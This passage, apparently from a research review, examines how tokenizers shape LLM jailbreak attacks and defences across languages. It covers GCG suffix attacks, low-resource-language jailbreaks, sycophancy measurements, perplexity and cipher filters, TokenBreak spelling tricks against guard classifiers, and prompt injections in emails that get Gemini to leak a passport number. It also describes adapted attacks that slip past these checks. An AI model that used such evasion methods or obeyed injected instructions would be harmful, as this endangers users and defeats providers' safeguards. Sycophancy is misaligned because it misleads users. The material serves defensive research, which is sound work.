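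Researchers can compare languages by counting the tokens in translations of the same sentence. Somide had such translations but used fertility, the number of tokens per word, and treated the ratio of two languages' fertilities as the ratio of their token counts. The two ratios are equal only if the translations have the same number of words. If an English sentence has 20 words and about 24 tokens, and its Zulu translation has 14 words and about 39 tokens, the Zulu version needs 1.6 times as many tokens, although its fertility is 2.3 times as high.

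Low fertility can also be misleading. Pramod found that the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model, uses only 1.10 tokens per Odia word. But 87.9% of these tokens are the same "unknown" marker, so most of the text is lost.

### Causes other than scarce data

BPE merges the most frequent pairs in the tokenizer's training text, so a language that is rare in that text gets few long tokens. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, first thought this was why their tokenizer needed about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. They twice added more Nepali text, but the figure didn't change.

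The actual cause was their software's pre-tokenization rule, taken from GPT-2, which treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In Devanagari, the script of Nepali and Hindi, most vowels are signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classifies these signs as marks rather than letters. The word *nepālī* ("Nepali") has three consonants and three vowel signs, so the rule cuts it into six chunks. BPE never merges across a cut, so the word takes at least six tokens however large the vocabulary is.

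A text can't have fewer tokens than chunks, so anyone can calculate a minimum fertility without training a tokenizer. For Nepali the minimum is 4.67 under GPT-2's rule and 1.14 under a rule that keeps marks with their letters. Regmi and colleagues then trained pairs of tokenizers that had 65,536 entries each and differed only in this rule.

| Nepali share of the tokenizer's training text | Tokens per word, letters only | Tokens per word, letters and marks |
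|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.84 | 1.97 |
| 50% | 4.78 | 1.58 |
| 95% | 4.76 | 1.47 |

With the old rule, adding Nepali text made almost no difference to fertility. The new rule cut fertility by two-thirds in the middle row. Whole Nepali words took up some of the vocabulary, which raised English fertility, but only by 2.1%. The old rule affected all 17 scripts and languages of this type that Regmi and colleagues checked, including Thai, Burmese and Tamil. It is still common. Of 1,345 popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 63.3% use a rule that recognises only letters.

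Scarce training data also raises the number of tokens per word, even when the rule is right. DeepSeek-V3's rule keeps marks with letters, yet its tokenizer needs 4.29 tokens per Nepali word, which Regmi and colleagues attribute to a lack of Devanagari in its training text. Grammar also affects the count. Zulu and Sesotho are related and both use Latin letters, but Zulu builds longer words from prefixes and suffixes and takes 2.75 tokens per word, compared with 1.70 for Sesotho.

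### Three predictions for attacks

High fertility should affect attacks in three ways. These are predictions from how GCG and safety training work, not experimental results.

**A fixed number of tokens covers less text in some scripts.** In the standard setup, which Eddoubi and colleagues also used, the attacker fixes the suffix's length in tokens before the search. Twenty tokens hold about 16 English words but fewer than two in N'Ko. The opening of the attacker's target reply would also take more tokens, and the search has to make every one of them likely. An attacker could use a longer suffix, which would slow down evaluations, or add a suffix in Latin letters to a request in N'Ko. The prediction therefore applies mainly to attacks that have to stay in one script, for example because a filter blocks mixed scripts.

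**Swapping one token may break a character.** Suppose a suffix for TinyLlama consists of Odia letters, each encoded as three byte tokens. The letter ଅ is encoded as the bytes E0 AC 85. An attacker can replace the last byte with 63 others, the middle one with 31 and the first with 14, and still have a valid character. Any other replacement leaves stray bytes that can't occur in text. At most 108 of the roughly 96,000 possible swaps for this letter would therefore stay the same after being decoded to text and tokenized again, and a random batch of 512 candidates would contain about 0.6 of them on average. To search efficiently, the attacker would have to rewrite the program to swap whole characters.

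**The tokenizer splits a harmful request in Odia into tokens unlike those in the model's safety training.** When Geh et al. and Wolf et al. split English requests into unusual tokens, models understood them but refused less often. A request in Odia might have the same effect without any manipulation, and it would work through a chat window because the provider's own tokenizer does the splitting. The comparison is imperfect, though, because byte tokens are the canonical tokenization of Odia, so a model that has learned any Odia learned it in this form. The model may instead lack safety training in Odia, which a better tokenizer wouldn't supply.

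The first two predictions suggest that high fertility makes an attacker's search harder, while the third suggests that it makes the search less necessary.

### Jailbreak tests in other languages

No published study appears to have run GCG or another gradient-guided attack in a non-Latin script, so the first two predictions remain untested. Studies that translate harmful requests and send them without a suffix provide indirect evidence for the third.

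Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, did this with Qwen2.5-14B:

| Language | Script | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 87.9% |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 92.0% |

The script alone doesn't determine the result, since the rates for the three Cyrillic languages range from 24.7% to 92.0%. Belarusian is close to Russian, which probably helps the model recognise harmful requests. Fertility could still differ among the three, but Ivanova doesn't report it. She also counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the rates for Bashkir and Tajik may include many nonsensical replies.

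When the judge checks for harmful content, incoherent replies can instead make a model appear safer. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that attacks on small models generally succeeded more often in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili. This is probably because the models couldn't write coherent Bengali or Swahili. High fertility could therefore make a model appear either safer or less safe, depending on the judge.

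*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports average fertility of 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word with two tokenizers, and no unknown tokens in any of its 12 languages. It concludes that poor script coverage does not explain why safety varies between the languages. That conclusion doesn't follow from this evidence, because the two tokenizers belong to IndicBERT and XLM-R, not to the chat models in the benchmark, such as Mistral 7B. Mistral's tokenizer uses byte fallback, so it would produce no unknown tokens even for a script that its vocabulary lacks entirely.

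The most direct claim about fertility and safety involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models in 38 languages. They gave each model an opinion and two ready-made replies, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, and recorded which reply had the higher average log-probability per token. The table shows how often the agreeing reply scored higher in each of three language groups.

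| Model | Well-resourced languages | Low-resource languages | Languages almost absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Shah and colleagues write that fertility "correlates strongly" with sycophancy in models such as Mistral and Qwen. They also argue that Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M provide causal evidence, because both have tokenizers that handle Indian scripts well and both did well in Indian languages. But their developers also trained them on more text in those languages, which would explain the result equally well.

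Much of the table might be explained by models failing to understand the text. A model that couldn't tell the two replies apart would prefer the agreeing one about half the time, and most of the figures in the last column are near 50%. But several models agreed with harmful statements more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao, which guessing doesn't explain. The measure also depends on the tokenizer. Bytes that complete a character are easy to predict, so they raise a reply's average, and two replies with different shares of these bytes aren't quite comparable.

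*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that even in languages where models often complied with harmful requests, their activations still distinguished those requests from harmless ones, though the signal was weaker. Adding a direction computed from well-resourced languages to the activations restored refusals in Qwen2.5 7B, and the direction had to be added most strongly for the languages with the least data. Retokenized English has a similar effect in OLMo 2, where adding a refusal direction also restored refusals. That similarity is the best support so far for the third prediction, though a lack of safety training in a language could weaken the signal just as well as unfamiliar tokens could.

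### Fertility or scarce training data?

Languages with high fertility (many tokens per word) usually have little text on the web, so a correlation between fertility and unsafe behaviour could come from either the fertility or the shortage of text. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) tried to separate the two in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*.

Yoo and colleagues worked with Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. For each language, they averaged the model's activations while it answered questions normally and subtracted the average while it played characters such as a soldier or an alien. The resulting vector represents the model's usual role as an assistant, and a longer vector means that the model separates this role more clearly from the characters. When they used a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages, the model gave harmful help 51.1% of the time. Pushing its activations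 towards the assistant role reduced this to 22.9%.

They then compared the directions with fertility (tokens per character) and with each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The last two rows come from regressions that include both factors.

| | Length of the direction | Similarity to the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with fertility | −0.755 | −0.875 |
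| Correlation with web share | 0.904 | 0.774 |
| Effect of fertility, controlling for web share | not significant (p = 0.544) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |
| Effect of web share, controlling for fertility | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | 0.485 (p = 0.002) |

Languages with high fertility (many tokens per word) had weaker assistant representations, but fertility added no detectable predictive value once web share was known. It still predicted how far a language's direction differed from the English one. This could be an effect of tokenization, or fertility may reflect differences in training data that web share misses. Web share is only a rough guide to what Qwen's developers trained on, and their tokenizer probably reflects their own mixture of text more closely.

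Evidence from ordinary tests is mixed. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that, across ten models and five school subjects, higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 regressions, 24 of them statistically significant. The paper acknowledges that scarce data probably explains part of this. Somide found almost no correlation (r = 0.039) between GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and their token counts relative to English. GPT-4o averaged 59.3% in Amharic, which has very high fertility, and 37.0% in Wolof, which has low fertility but very little text online. Amharic was the only one of the 15 languages in a non-Latin script, so the result is weak evidence about scripts in general.

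Splitting words into more tokens may even help with languages that a model never saw in training. Meister found that higher tokenizer fertility tended to go with lower error in predicting text from a collection mostly in such languages (a correlation of −0.57).

The clearest evidence comes from Regmi and colleagues, who trained three small models on Nepali and English. The first used the old pre-tokenization rule and the second used the new one, each with 4 billion training tokens. The third used the old rule with 6.36 billion tokens, enough to cover the same text as the second. Their errors on new Nepali text were 0.4080, 0.3899 and 0.3925 bits per byte, respectively. Training on the same amount of text therefore closed about 86% of the gap between the rules, although the third model used 1.59 times as much computing power as the second. This suggests that much of the harm from high fertility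 arises because a fixed number of training tokens covers less text. The same could happen in safety training if developers set its length in tokens, but these models had no safety training.

### Fairer tokenizers

Changing the pre-tokenization rule is the easiest remedy for the scripts it affects. Regmi and colleagues trained pairs of tokenizers for Nepali and four other languages, and fertility fell from 3.36 to 1.32 in Hindi and from 7.48 to 2.11 in Malayalam. But a developer can't easily apply the new rule to a finished model, because the model was trained on the old tokens.

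*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (Foroutan, Meister and colleagues, 2025) changes how BPE chooses merges so that languages with a lot of text no longer dominate. Before each merge, the algorithm finds the language with the worst compression on a set of translated sentences, then picks the most frequent pair in that language. If a sentence takes 25 tokens in English, 30 in Greek and 60 in Tamil, the next merge comes from Tamil text. The algorithm switches to another language once Tamil no longer has the worst compression.

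Inequality between languages was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language needs the same number of tokens for the same content and approaches 1 as the differences grow. With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, parity-aware BPE lowered the coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. Average fertility rose slightly, from 3.99 to 4.08 tokens per word, so the method redistributes tokens between languages instead of reducing the total. Like standard BPE, it merges only within chunks, so it can't overcome a bad pre-tokenization rule. A Nepali tokenizer with GPT-2's rule would stay above 4.67 tokens per word however many merges were chosen for Nepali.

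To check for side effects, Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters and tested them in 22 languages. They used a hybrid version that makes half of its merges the ordinary way. Average accuracy rose in 14 languages and fell in six, mostly by less than the margin of error. None of the 12 benchmarks covers refusals or jailbreaks; the closest tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Regmi and colleagues measured only how well their models predict text, so neither study shows whether a fairer tokenizer makes a model safer.

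The two Nepali tokenizers would suit such a test because they differ in only one rule, but one produces three times as many tokens per word as the other. Researchers could train a larger chat model with each tokenizer, using the same text and the same English refusal training, and then send both models harmful requests in Nepali. If the third prediction is right, the model with the old rule should refuse less often, even when both understand Nepali equally well. Running GCG with Nepali suffixes on both models would test the first two predictions.

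## Perplexity filters and other input checks

A provider can check a prompt before the model answers it, and block or edit anything suspicious. Many of these checks count a prompt's tokens or score them one by one, so the same text can pass with one tokenizer and fail with another.

### Perplexity in whole prompts and in windows

A suffix that a program has optimised usually looks like gibberish, which language models predict badly. A perplexity filter runs a language model over the prompt, records the probability that the model gave each token, and computes

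perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where n is the number of tokens. The filter blocks the prompt if the result is above a threshold. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens.

The average can hide a short strange passage. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 per token on a request of 180 tokens and 9 per token on a 20-token suffix. The average is 3.6, which gives an unremarkable perplexity of 37. A windowed filter instead computes the perplexity of each stretch of w tokens and keeps the highest value:

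windowed perplexity = max over s of exp(−(1/w) · Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})), with t running from s to s + w − 1

Any window inside the suffix then has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the request is.

### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

Both formulas divide by a number of tokens. Take a text of 80 bytes with a total negative log-probability of 60 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and split it in two ways:

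| Number of tokens | Nats per token | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 20.1 | 1.08 |
| 30 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.08 |

The text is equally improbable in both rows, but its perplexity is almost three times as high in the first. Bits per byte instead divides the total by the length in bytes, 60 / (80 × ln 2), so the number of tokens has no effect. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) lists bits per byte and byte-level perplexity among the ways to compare models with different tokenizers. Byte-level perplexity is exp(60/80), or 2.1, for both splits.

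The example assumes that both models give the text the same total probability. In practice the total also depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show with untrained models that treat every token as equally likely. For such a model, bits per byte equals tokens per byte times log₂|V|. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, and the two changes don't cancel. Two such models, using released tokenizers of 200,000 tokens each, differed by 0.88 bits per byte on the same English text. Measuring in bytes therefore removes the tokenizer's most obvious effect on a threshold, but not all of its effect.

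Most filters use perplexity per token. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, describe an early one by Alon and Kamfonas, who found in 2023 that nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 and that a threshold near that value worked best. A perplexity of 1,000 is about 10 bits per token, so the filter blocks text above 2.5 bits per byte if tokens average 4 bytes, but only text above 3.7 bits per byte if they average 2.7 bytes. On a model that reads single bytes, the same threshold would be 10 bits per byte. The filter would then block almost nothing, because even a model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would need only 8 bits per byte.

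A large vocabulary makes random tokens stand out more. If a suffix's tokens are drawn uniformly at random, no model can have an expected loss below log|V| per token. The suffix should therefore have a perplexity of roughly 32,000 or more with Llama 2's vocabulary, and 256,000 or more with Gemini Pro's. Suffixes from a real search are less random. The estimate also holds only if the filter splits the suffix into the same tokens as the attacker did.

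The right threshold also depends on the script. Suppose a model's loss on a letter is 6 nats. If the letter is one token, its perplexity is 403. If it is split into three byte tokens with the same total loss, the perplexity is only 7.4, because perplexity uses the average loss per token. The total can stay the same because the model can often guess the rest of a character from its first bytes. A filter could therefore miss more attacks in scripts that the tokenizer splits into bytes. But models also tend to predict these languages badly for lack of training data, which raises the total loss. We can't tell from arithmetic which effect is larger for a given script. The script also changes how much text a filter checks at once. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, a window of ten tokens covers about eight words of English but only one of Amharic. The safest course is to set a separate threshold for each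 model and script, using ordinary text in that script.

### The 2023 tests

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested both kinds of filter on five open-weight models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model computed the perplexity of its own prompts, and the windowed filter used windows of ten tokens. The researchers set each threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain AdvBench requests, so only the suffix could trigger the filter.

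The filters blocked practically every GCG prompt. The most that got through was 1%, on ChatGLM with the unwindowed filter. But they also blocked many ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval:

| Model | Blocked by plain filter | Blocked by windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Guanaco 7B | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| MPT 7B | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| ChatGLM 6B | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Falcon 7B | 2.7% | 3.9% |
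| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

Vicuna and Guanaco use the same tokenizer, but the plain filter blocked twice as many ordinary prompts on Vicuna, so the false-alarm rate depends on more than the tokenizer.

Attacks are rare, so even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block many harmless prompts for each attack it stops. If 100 prompts in a million contained a suffix, a windowed filter with the average false-positive rate would block about 89,000 harmless prompts to stop those 100. The researchers thought this untenable and suggested sending flagged prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them.

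They also had GCG optimise for low perplexity and compliance together, but it did this badly. When the suffixes almost always passed the plain filter, only 20% passed the windowed one, and adding the suffixes worked no better than sending the harmful request alone. The researchers limited this finding to the optimisers available in 2023.

### Counting pairs of tokens

Boreiko and colleagues built a filter that needs no neural network. They split about a trillion tokens of Dolma, a public collection of mostly English text, with Llama 2's tokenizer and counted how often each token follows each other token. The estimated probability of token b after token a is

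P(b | a) = count(a followed by b) / count(a)

with one added to the count of every pair, so that a new pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities. A prompt fails if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through.

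The filter uses Llama 2's tokenizer for every target model, so the threshold has the same meaning across models. It reduced the success rates of ordinary GCG and random search to about zero. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted each attack to the filter. The table shows average success rates over the ten models described earlier.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with template | 89% | 82% |
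| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

GCG's success rate fell by only four percentage points. The drop averaged ten points on the three models that share the filter's tokenizer (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 13B) and two points on the other seven. GCG had a higher success rate on the first three to begin with, but the relative drop was also larger, at 23% compared with 9%.

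The shared tokenizer may not be the reason. The unadapted random search used rarer pairs of tokens on Llama 2 7B than on Llama 3.1 8B, and many of them never occur in Dolma. A filter against rare pairs hinders an attack more if the attack relies on them. After adaptation, the attacks seldom used pairs absent from Dolma. GCG's successful suffixes for Llama 2 7B contained a higher proportion of pairs typical of Reddit, and a lower proportion typical of computer code, than Dolma as a whole.

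A stricter threshold stops more attacks. On 50 requests to Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded 90% of the time without a filter, 62% with the standard threshold, and about 25% at most with a threshold that blocks 5% of ordinary text.

Boreiko and colleagues also tried filters based on Llama 2's own perplexity, measured over whole prompts and over windows within them. Attacks had the same 62% success rate against both. They needed about seven times as much computation as attacks without a filter, because every candidate had to go through the large model. With the pair-counting filter, they needed 1.5 times as much. The researchers argue that the extra computation makes a model look safer than it is. That seems right for a determined attacker, though a sevenfold increase could still discourage a casual one.

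Nurlanov and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter on Llama 2, with the threshold set to reject 5% of users' prompts in ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. With the filter, RAILS still succeeded on 38% of requests, down from about 90%, and GCG on 14%, down from about 44%. BEAST succeeded on none, with or without the filter. GCG's 14% is higher than in the 2023 tests, where almost nothing passed, and the choice of threshold may explain the difference. Real conversations probably include code, pasted documents and several languages, so a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be looser than one set on short English requests.

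### False alarms by language

Measured false-alarm rates for different languages are hard to find, but Boreiko and colleagues provide some for their pair-counting filter. They translated 300 HarmBench requests into twelve languages, without adding any suffix, and recorded how many the filter blocked.

| Language | Script | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| English (original) | Latin | 0.3% |
| Turkish | Latin | 17.3% |
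| Spanish | Latin | 26.3% |
| German | Latin | 29.0% |
| French | Latin | 37.7% |
| Czech | Latin | 51.7% |
| Polish | Latin | 52.3% |
| Hungarian | Latin | 60.3% |
| Finnish | Latin | 68.7% |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 1.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 0.3% |
| Korean | Hangul | 0.0% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.0% |

Boreiko and colleagues attribute the differences in blocking rates between languages to morphology, since the rate averaged 41.8% for languages that build long words from many parts and 15.5% for the others. But the rates match script much more closely. The filter blocked at least 17% of requests in every Latin-script language except English, and at most 1% in every language written in another script. Russian, which they count as morphologically hard, had a rate of 1.0%, while French, which they count as simple, had a rate of 37.7%.

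The tokenizer probably explains this, though nobody has tested the explanation. Llama 2's tokenizer splits Finnish into pieces that also occur in English words. In Dolma, these pieces usually come before other English pieces, so the Finnish combinations look extremely rare. Korean pieces hardly ever occur in English text, so the counts for what follows them come mostly from Korean and similar text. For characters missing from its vocabulary, the tokenizer uses byte tokens, and UTF-8 limits which bytes can come next.

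With this filter, the languages with the most tokens per word don't have the most false alarms. This doesn't necessarily make their speakers safer, because a filter that never blocks Korean may be unable to tell Korean from Korean gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues ran no attacks in other languages.

### Readable attacks

Perplexity filters can only detect attacks that look strange. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Shi, Lin and colleagues tested one at Google DeepMind against hidden email instructions telling Gemini to send the user's passport number to the attacker. Their Beam Search attack produces strings of unrelated tokens, while their Actor Critic and TAP attacks produce readable English. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms on harmless emails, the filter detected 75% of the Beam Search strings on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% on Gemini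 1.5 Pro, but none of the readable attacks on either model. (68.75% is 11 out of 16, so the sample was probably small.) Windows of 20 tokens worked best, but Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause more false alarms than the test emails did.

The results for Gemini 2.0 were much worse. Here the attacker tried to obtain the passport number through a calendar invitation, and the filter again had a false-alarm rate of 1%.

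| Attack | No filter | Filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

On Gemini 2.0, the filter hardly affected Beam Search, even though it had detected most of Beam Search's strings on Gemini 1.5. Shi and colleagues report different measures for the two models: the share of strings detected for Gemini 1.5, and the success rate of the attacker's best string for Gemini 2.0. A filter with a high detection rate can still offer little protection, because the attacker needs only one string that works. If a filter detects each string with a probability of 75%, independently of the others, an attacker with 16 strings has a 99% chance that at least one will pass.

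Two of the three attacks became less successful when adapted to the filter. Shi and colleagues suspect that the filter gives the search a poor signal, while strings optimised without it remain effective. Adversarial training worked better than the filter against gibberish attacks. Without any filter, Beam Search succeeded 0% of the time in the calendar test on Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on such attacks. TAP still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

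Pratap and colleagues found that a perplexity filter also missed jailbreaks written by people. They collected 100 fluent prompts, such as role-playing scenarios, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 trials. Changing the tokenizer would not fix this, because the prompts are ordinary text and a tokenizer splits them into ordinary tokens.

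### Counting characters per token

Some attackers disguise a request with a cipher or an encoding that the model can decode. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, detect such text with the tokenizer alone. Encoded text is rare in a BPE tokenizer's training text, so it ends up as many short tokens. Their filter computes

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. In one of their examples, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher that shifts every letter three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter costs almost nothing to run, since the provider has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

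They tested it on about 20,000 English prompts and five encoded versions of each. The best threshold depended on the tokenizer:

| Tokenizer | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% |

About five-sixths of these prompts were encoded, so the accuracy mostly reflects how well the filter detects encoded text. If all the errors with Gemma 3's tokenizer were false alarms, the filter would have flagged about 2% of the ordinary English prompts.

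Perplexity alone did not separate the encoded prompts from the ordinary ones well. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because dividing by more tokens makes a strange text look more normal. Perplexity and characters per token probably have opposite weaknesses. A GCG suffix can consist of long, common word pieces in a senseless order, which would give it a high perplexity but a normal number of characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan didn't test such suffixes.

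The filter's main problem is that ordinary text in high-fertility languages also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the filter became much worse at telling encoded text from ordinary Chinese and Arabic, though they give no false-alarm rates by language. Figures from the previous section allow a rough estimate. Gemma 3's tokenizer uses 0.37 tokens per character of Thai, or 2.7 characters per token. This is below its threshold of 2.81, so the filter would flag average Thai text. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Amharic words would have to average 26 characters to stay above the threshold, while English words need fewer than four.

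To correct this, Zychlinski and Kainan add GPT-2's tokenizer, which was trained mostly on English. It splits most Chinese or Arabic characters into pieces of their byte codes. Each piece decodes to at least one character, usually a replacement mark, so the decoded pieces are longer than the original text. The greeting 你好吗 has three characters but takes six tokens, so the ratio of decoded length to original length is at least two. For text in Latin letters, the ratio is one. The filter can use this ratio to recognise unfamiliar scripts and treat them separately.

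This doesn't help Latin-script languages with high fertility. Zulu takes 2.75 tokens per word with GPT-4o's tokenizer, so a Zulu text would need about eight characters per word, counting spaces, to avoid a flag. GPT-2's tokenizer would give it a ratio of one, the same as English. Zychlinski and Kainan also didn't test encoded text in other scripts, so a provider that exempted those scripts wouldn't know what it was letting through.

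### The tokenizers of guard classifiers

Many providers screen prompts with a guard classifier, which has its own tokenizer and may split a prompt differently from the model it protects. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) looked for attacks that exploit this difference. They made small spelling changes that altered the classifier's tokens but left the text understandable to people and chat models.

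They tested nine classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic comments, on 1,000 examples apiece. The table shows how many examples each classifier detected originally but missed after the changes.

| Task | BPE (RoBERTa) | WordPiece (BERT or DistilBERT) | Unigram (DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 25.3% | 76.1% | 0% |

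The Unigram classifiers kept their accuracy on all three tasks. Schulz and colleagues explain that Unigram compares the possible splits of a word and picks the most probable, so a familiar word tends to stay in one piece even when the letters around it change. BPE and WordPiece more often broke up the words the classifiers relied on.

In this comparison, each type of tokenizer came with a different family of models, so the models' architecture and training could also explain the result. The defence that Schulz and colleagues propose provides better evidence because it changes how the text is split without changing the classifier. It first splits the text with a Unigram tokenizer, then translates each piece into the classifier's own tokens.

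| Task and classifier | Missed before | Missed with Unigram splits |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, BPE | 2.1% | 0% |
| Prompt injection, WordPiece | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Spam, BPE | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Spam, WordPiece | 78.9% | 29.7% |
| Toxic comments, BPE | 25.3% | 18.9% |
| Toxic comments, WordPiece | 76.1% | 22.9% |

The average fell from 33.1% to 12.6% without any retraining. Token boundaries therefore caused much of the weakness, at least in the WordPiece classifiers. Schulz and colleagues don't report how the unfamiliar splits affected accuracy on unaltered text, which a provider would need to know before using the defence.

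A robust tokenizer also doesn't guarantee a good detector. On unaltered prompts, the Unigram classifier for prompt injection detected only 35.6% of the examples, compared with 62.2% for the BPE one. The BPE classifier still caught about 61% after losing 2.1% of its detections. Schulz and colleagues also mention a separate 2025 attack, designed for Unigram tokenizers, that worked on Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, although the altered prompts were often hard for the target model to interpret.

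Guard classifiers also tend to do worse in languages with little training data. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared its own multilingual detector with 14 others. Most of the others did well in English and much worse in low-resource languages, while GPT and Claude models, used as judges without extra training, performed consistently. The paper suggests that the weaker detectors had seen too little of these languages in fine-tuning. A tokenizer that splits text in these languages into very short pieces could also contribute, but the comparison didn't isolate its effect.

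### Checks that edit the prompt

A provider can remove the suspicious part of a prompt instead of rejecting the whole prompt. Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *Adversarial Suffix Filtering*, divide each prompt into sentence-like segments, label each segment with a small BERT classifier and delete those that look like part of a suffix. The model then receives only the request, which it must still refuse itself. They collected about 419,000 suffixes from GCG and related attacks and trained the classifier on roughly 70% of them. The filter reduced the success rate of suffix attacks to below 4%.

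Its classifier uses WordPiece, the type of tokenizer that did worst in the *TokenBreak* tests. Those tests altered readable words, so the result may not apply to a classifier that looks for gibberish. False alarms in other languages seem a more likely problem, because the harmless examples in its training data were English instructions. A Finnish or Zulu sentence broken into many small pieces could resemble an adversarial suffix, and the filter would then delete part of a user's question.

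Erase-and-Check, an earlier method that Pratap and colleagues describe, deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit of d, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If a suffix has at most d tokens, one of these versions is the bare request, so the method is guaranteed to detect the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects the request alone. But the number of tokens in a suffix depends on the tokenizer. In the RAILS experiments, suffixes that averaged 20.2 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer averaged 27.0 with Baichuan2's, so a limit of 20 could cover such a suffix with one tokenizer and miss it with the other. A defender would do better to set d well above the expected length, though the filter would then have to run more times. The limit made no difference against the fluent jailbreaks in Pratap and colleagues' audit, because they had no suffix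 to delete.

Like BPE-dropout, other methods disrupt the prompt's tokens and rely on ordinary text surviving the damage better than an attack does. SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's replies. Its developers reported that changing 10% of the characters reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. However, Pratap and colleagues found that random character changes raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which models refused less often when the usual tokens of a harmful request were broken up.

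Shi and colleagues tested spotlighting, which inserts a special marker every eight characters into text from outside sources and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. They found that it works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's instructions. It reduced Beam Search's success rate on Gemini 2.0 to 13.0%, but the rate rose to 64.8% when they adapted the attack. The markers also roughly double the number of tokens in the outside text. Shi and colleagues expect spotlighting to work poorly in Chinese and Japanese, where a single character can mean a whole word and so survives between two markers.
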